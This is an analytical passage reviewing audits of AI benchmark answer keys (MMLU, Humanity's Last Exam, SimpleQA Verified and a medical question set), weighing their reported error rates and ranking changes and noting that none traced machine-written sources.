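Gema and colleagues had fourteen experts re-check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. They estimate that 6.49% of the test's questions are faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions checked, including 33 with the wrong answer marked as correct.

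They also report large changes in ranking. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to joint first when only sound questions counted. But only 43 sound questions remained, and the scores of the ten models compared correspond to between 37 and 40 right answers, so one question could move a model several places.

Faulty questions alone can't explain another change, GPT-4's drop from 91% to 43% on human sexuality, because a model that gets 9% of questions wrong can't fall that far unless most of the questions are removed. It is more likely that the two evaluations differed in how they were run or how the model's answers were read. The error rate is much better evidence than the new rankings.

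**Humanity's Last Exam.** The exam accepted only questions that several leading models answered incorrectly, and it offered prizes of up to $5,000. According to the preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Requiring models to fail also made wrong answer keys more likely to get through, as in FACTS Parametric.

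Before release, the organisers had students solve two samples of 200 questions and revised the exam after each round. They estimated the final expert disagreement rate at 15.4%. If that figure comes from the second sample alone, its 95% interval is about 11% to 21%.

Zhai and colleagues later reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they were, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs affected only the written explanation, which doesn't count towards scores. The researchers required positive evidence that an answer was right and didn't accept agreement among models as proof.

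**SimpleQA Verified.** Haas and colleagues dropped 12% of the questions when they reconciled conflicting sources. This figure doesn't measure how many answer keys were wrong, because some of the dropped keys may have been right and the researchers corrected others instead of dropping them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 during this step.

Judging by the published scores, two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places between SimpleQA and the final version. DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. The corrections may have contributed little to these swaps. When choosing which questions to keep, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed, and only GPT-4o and the two Claude models scored significantly lower on the final version. Haas and colleagues give scores after each step only for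 Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can't separate the effect of better answer keys from that of harder questions.

| Audit | Items checked | Main result | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, by Gema and colleagues | 5,700 | About 6.5% of the test is faulty | Large changes in the worst subjects, but from few questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam, by its organisers | Two samples of 200 | Experts disagreed with 15.4% | Not reported |
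| Humanity's Last Exam, by Zhai and colleagues | 2,500 | 668 accepted, 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain | One tie broken |
| SimpleQA, by Haas and colleagues | 1,218 | 145 removed over sources or ambiguity | Two neighbouring pairs swapped, perhaps because of harder questions |
| Medical questions, in *From Small to Large* | 612 | 125 keys rejected by two model reviewers | One tie broken |

None of these five audits describes a search for machine-written sources. Gema and colleagues sorted faults into five types and Zhai and colleagues into 19, but the types describe what is wrong with an item, not where the wrong answer came from. The omission hardly matters for MMLU, given its age, but it matters most for SimpleQA, whose annotators took their answers from web pages in 2024. The links are public, so an outsider could date the pages behind the 1,000 remaining questions and trace the newest pages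 first.
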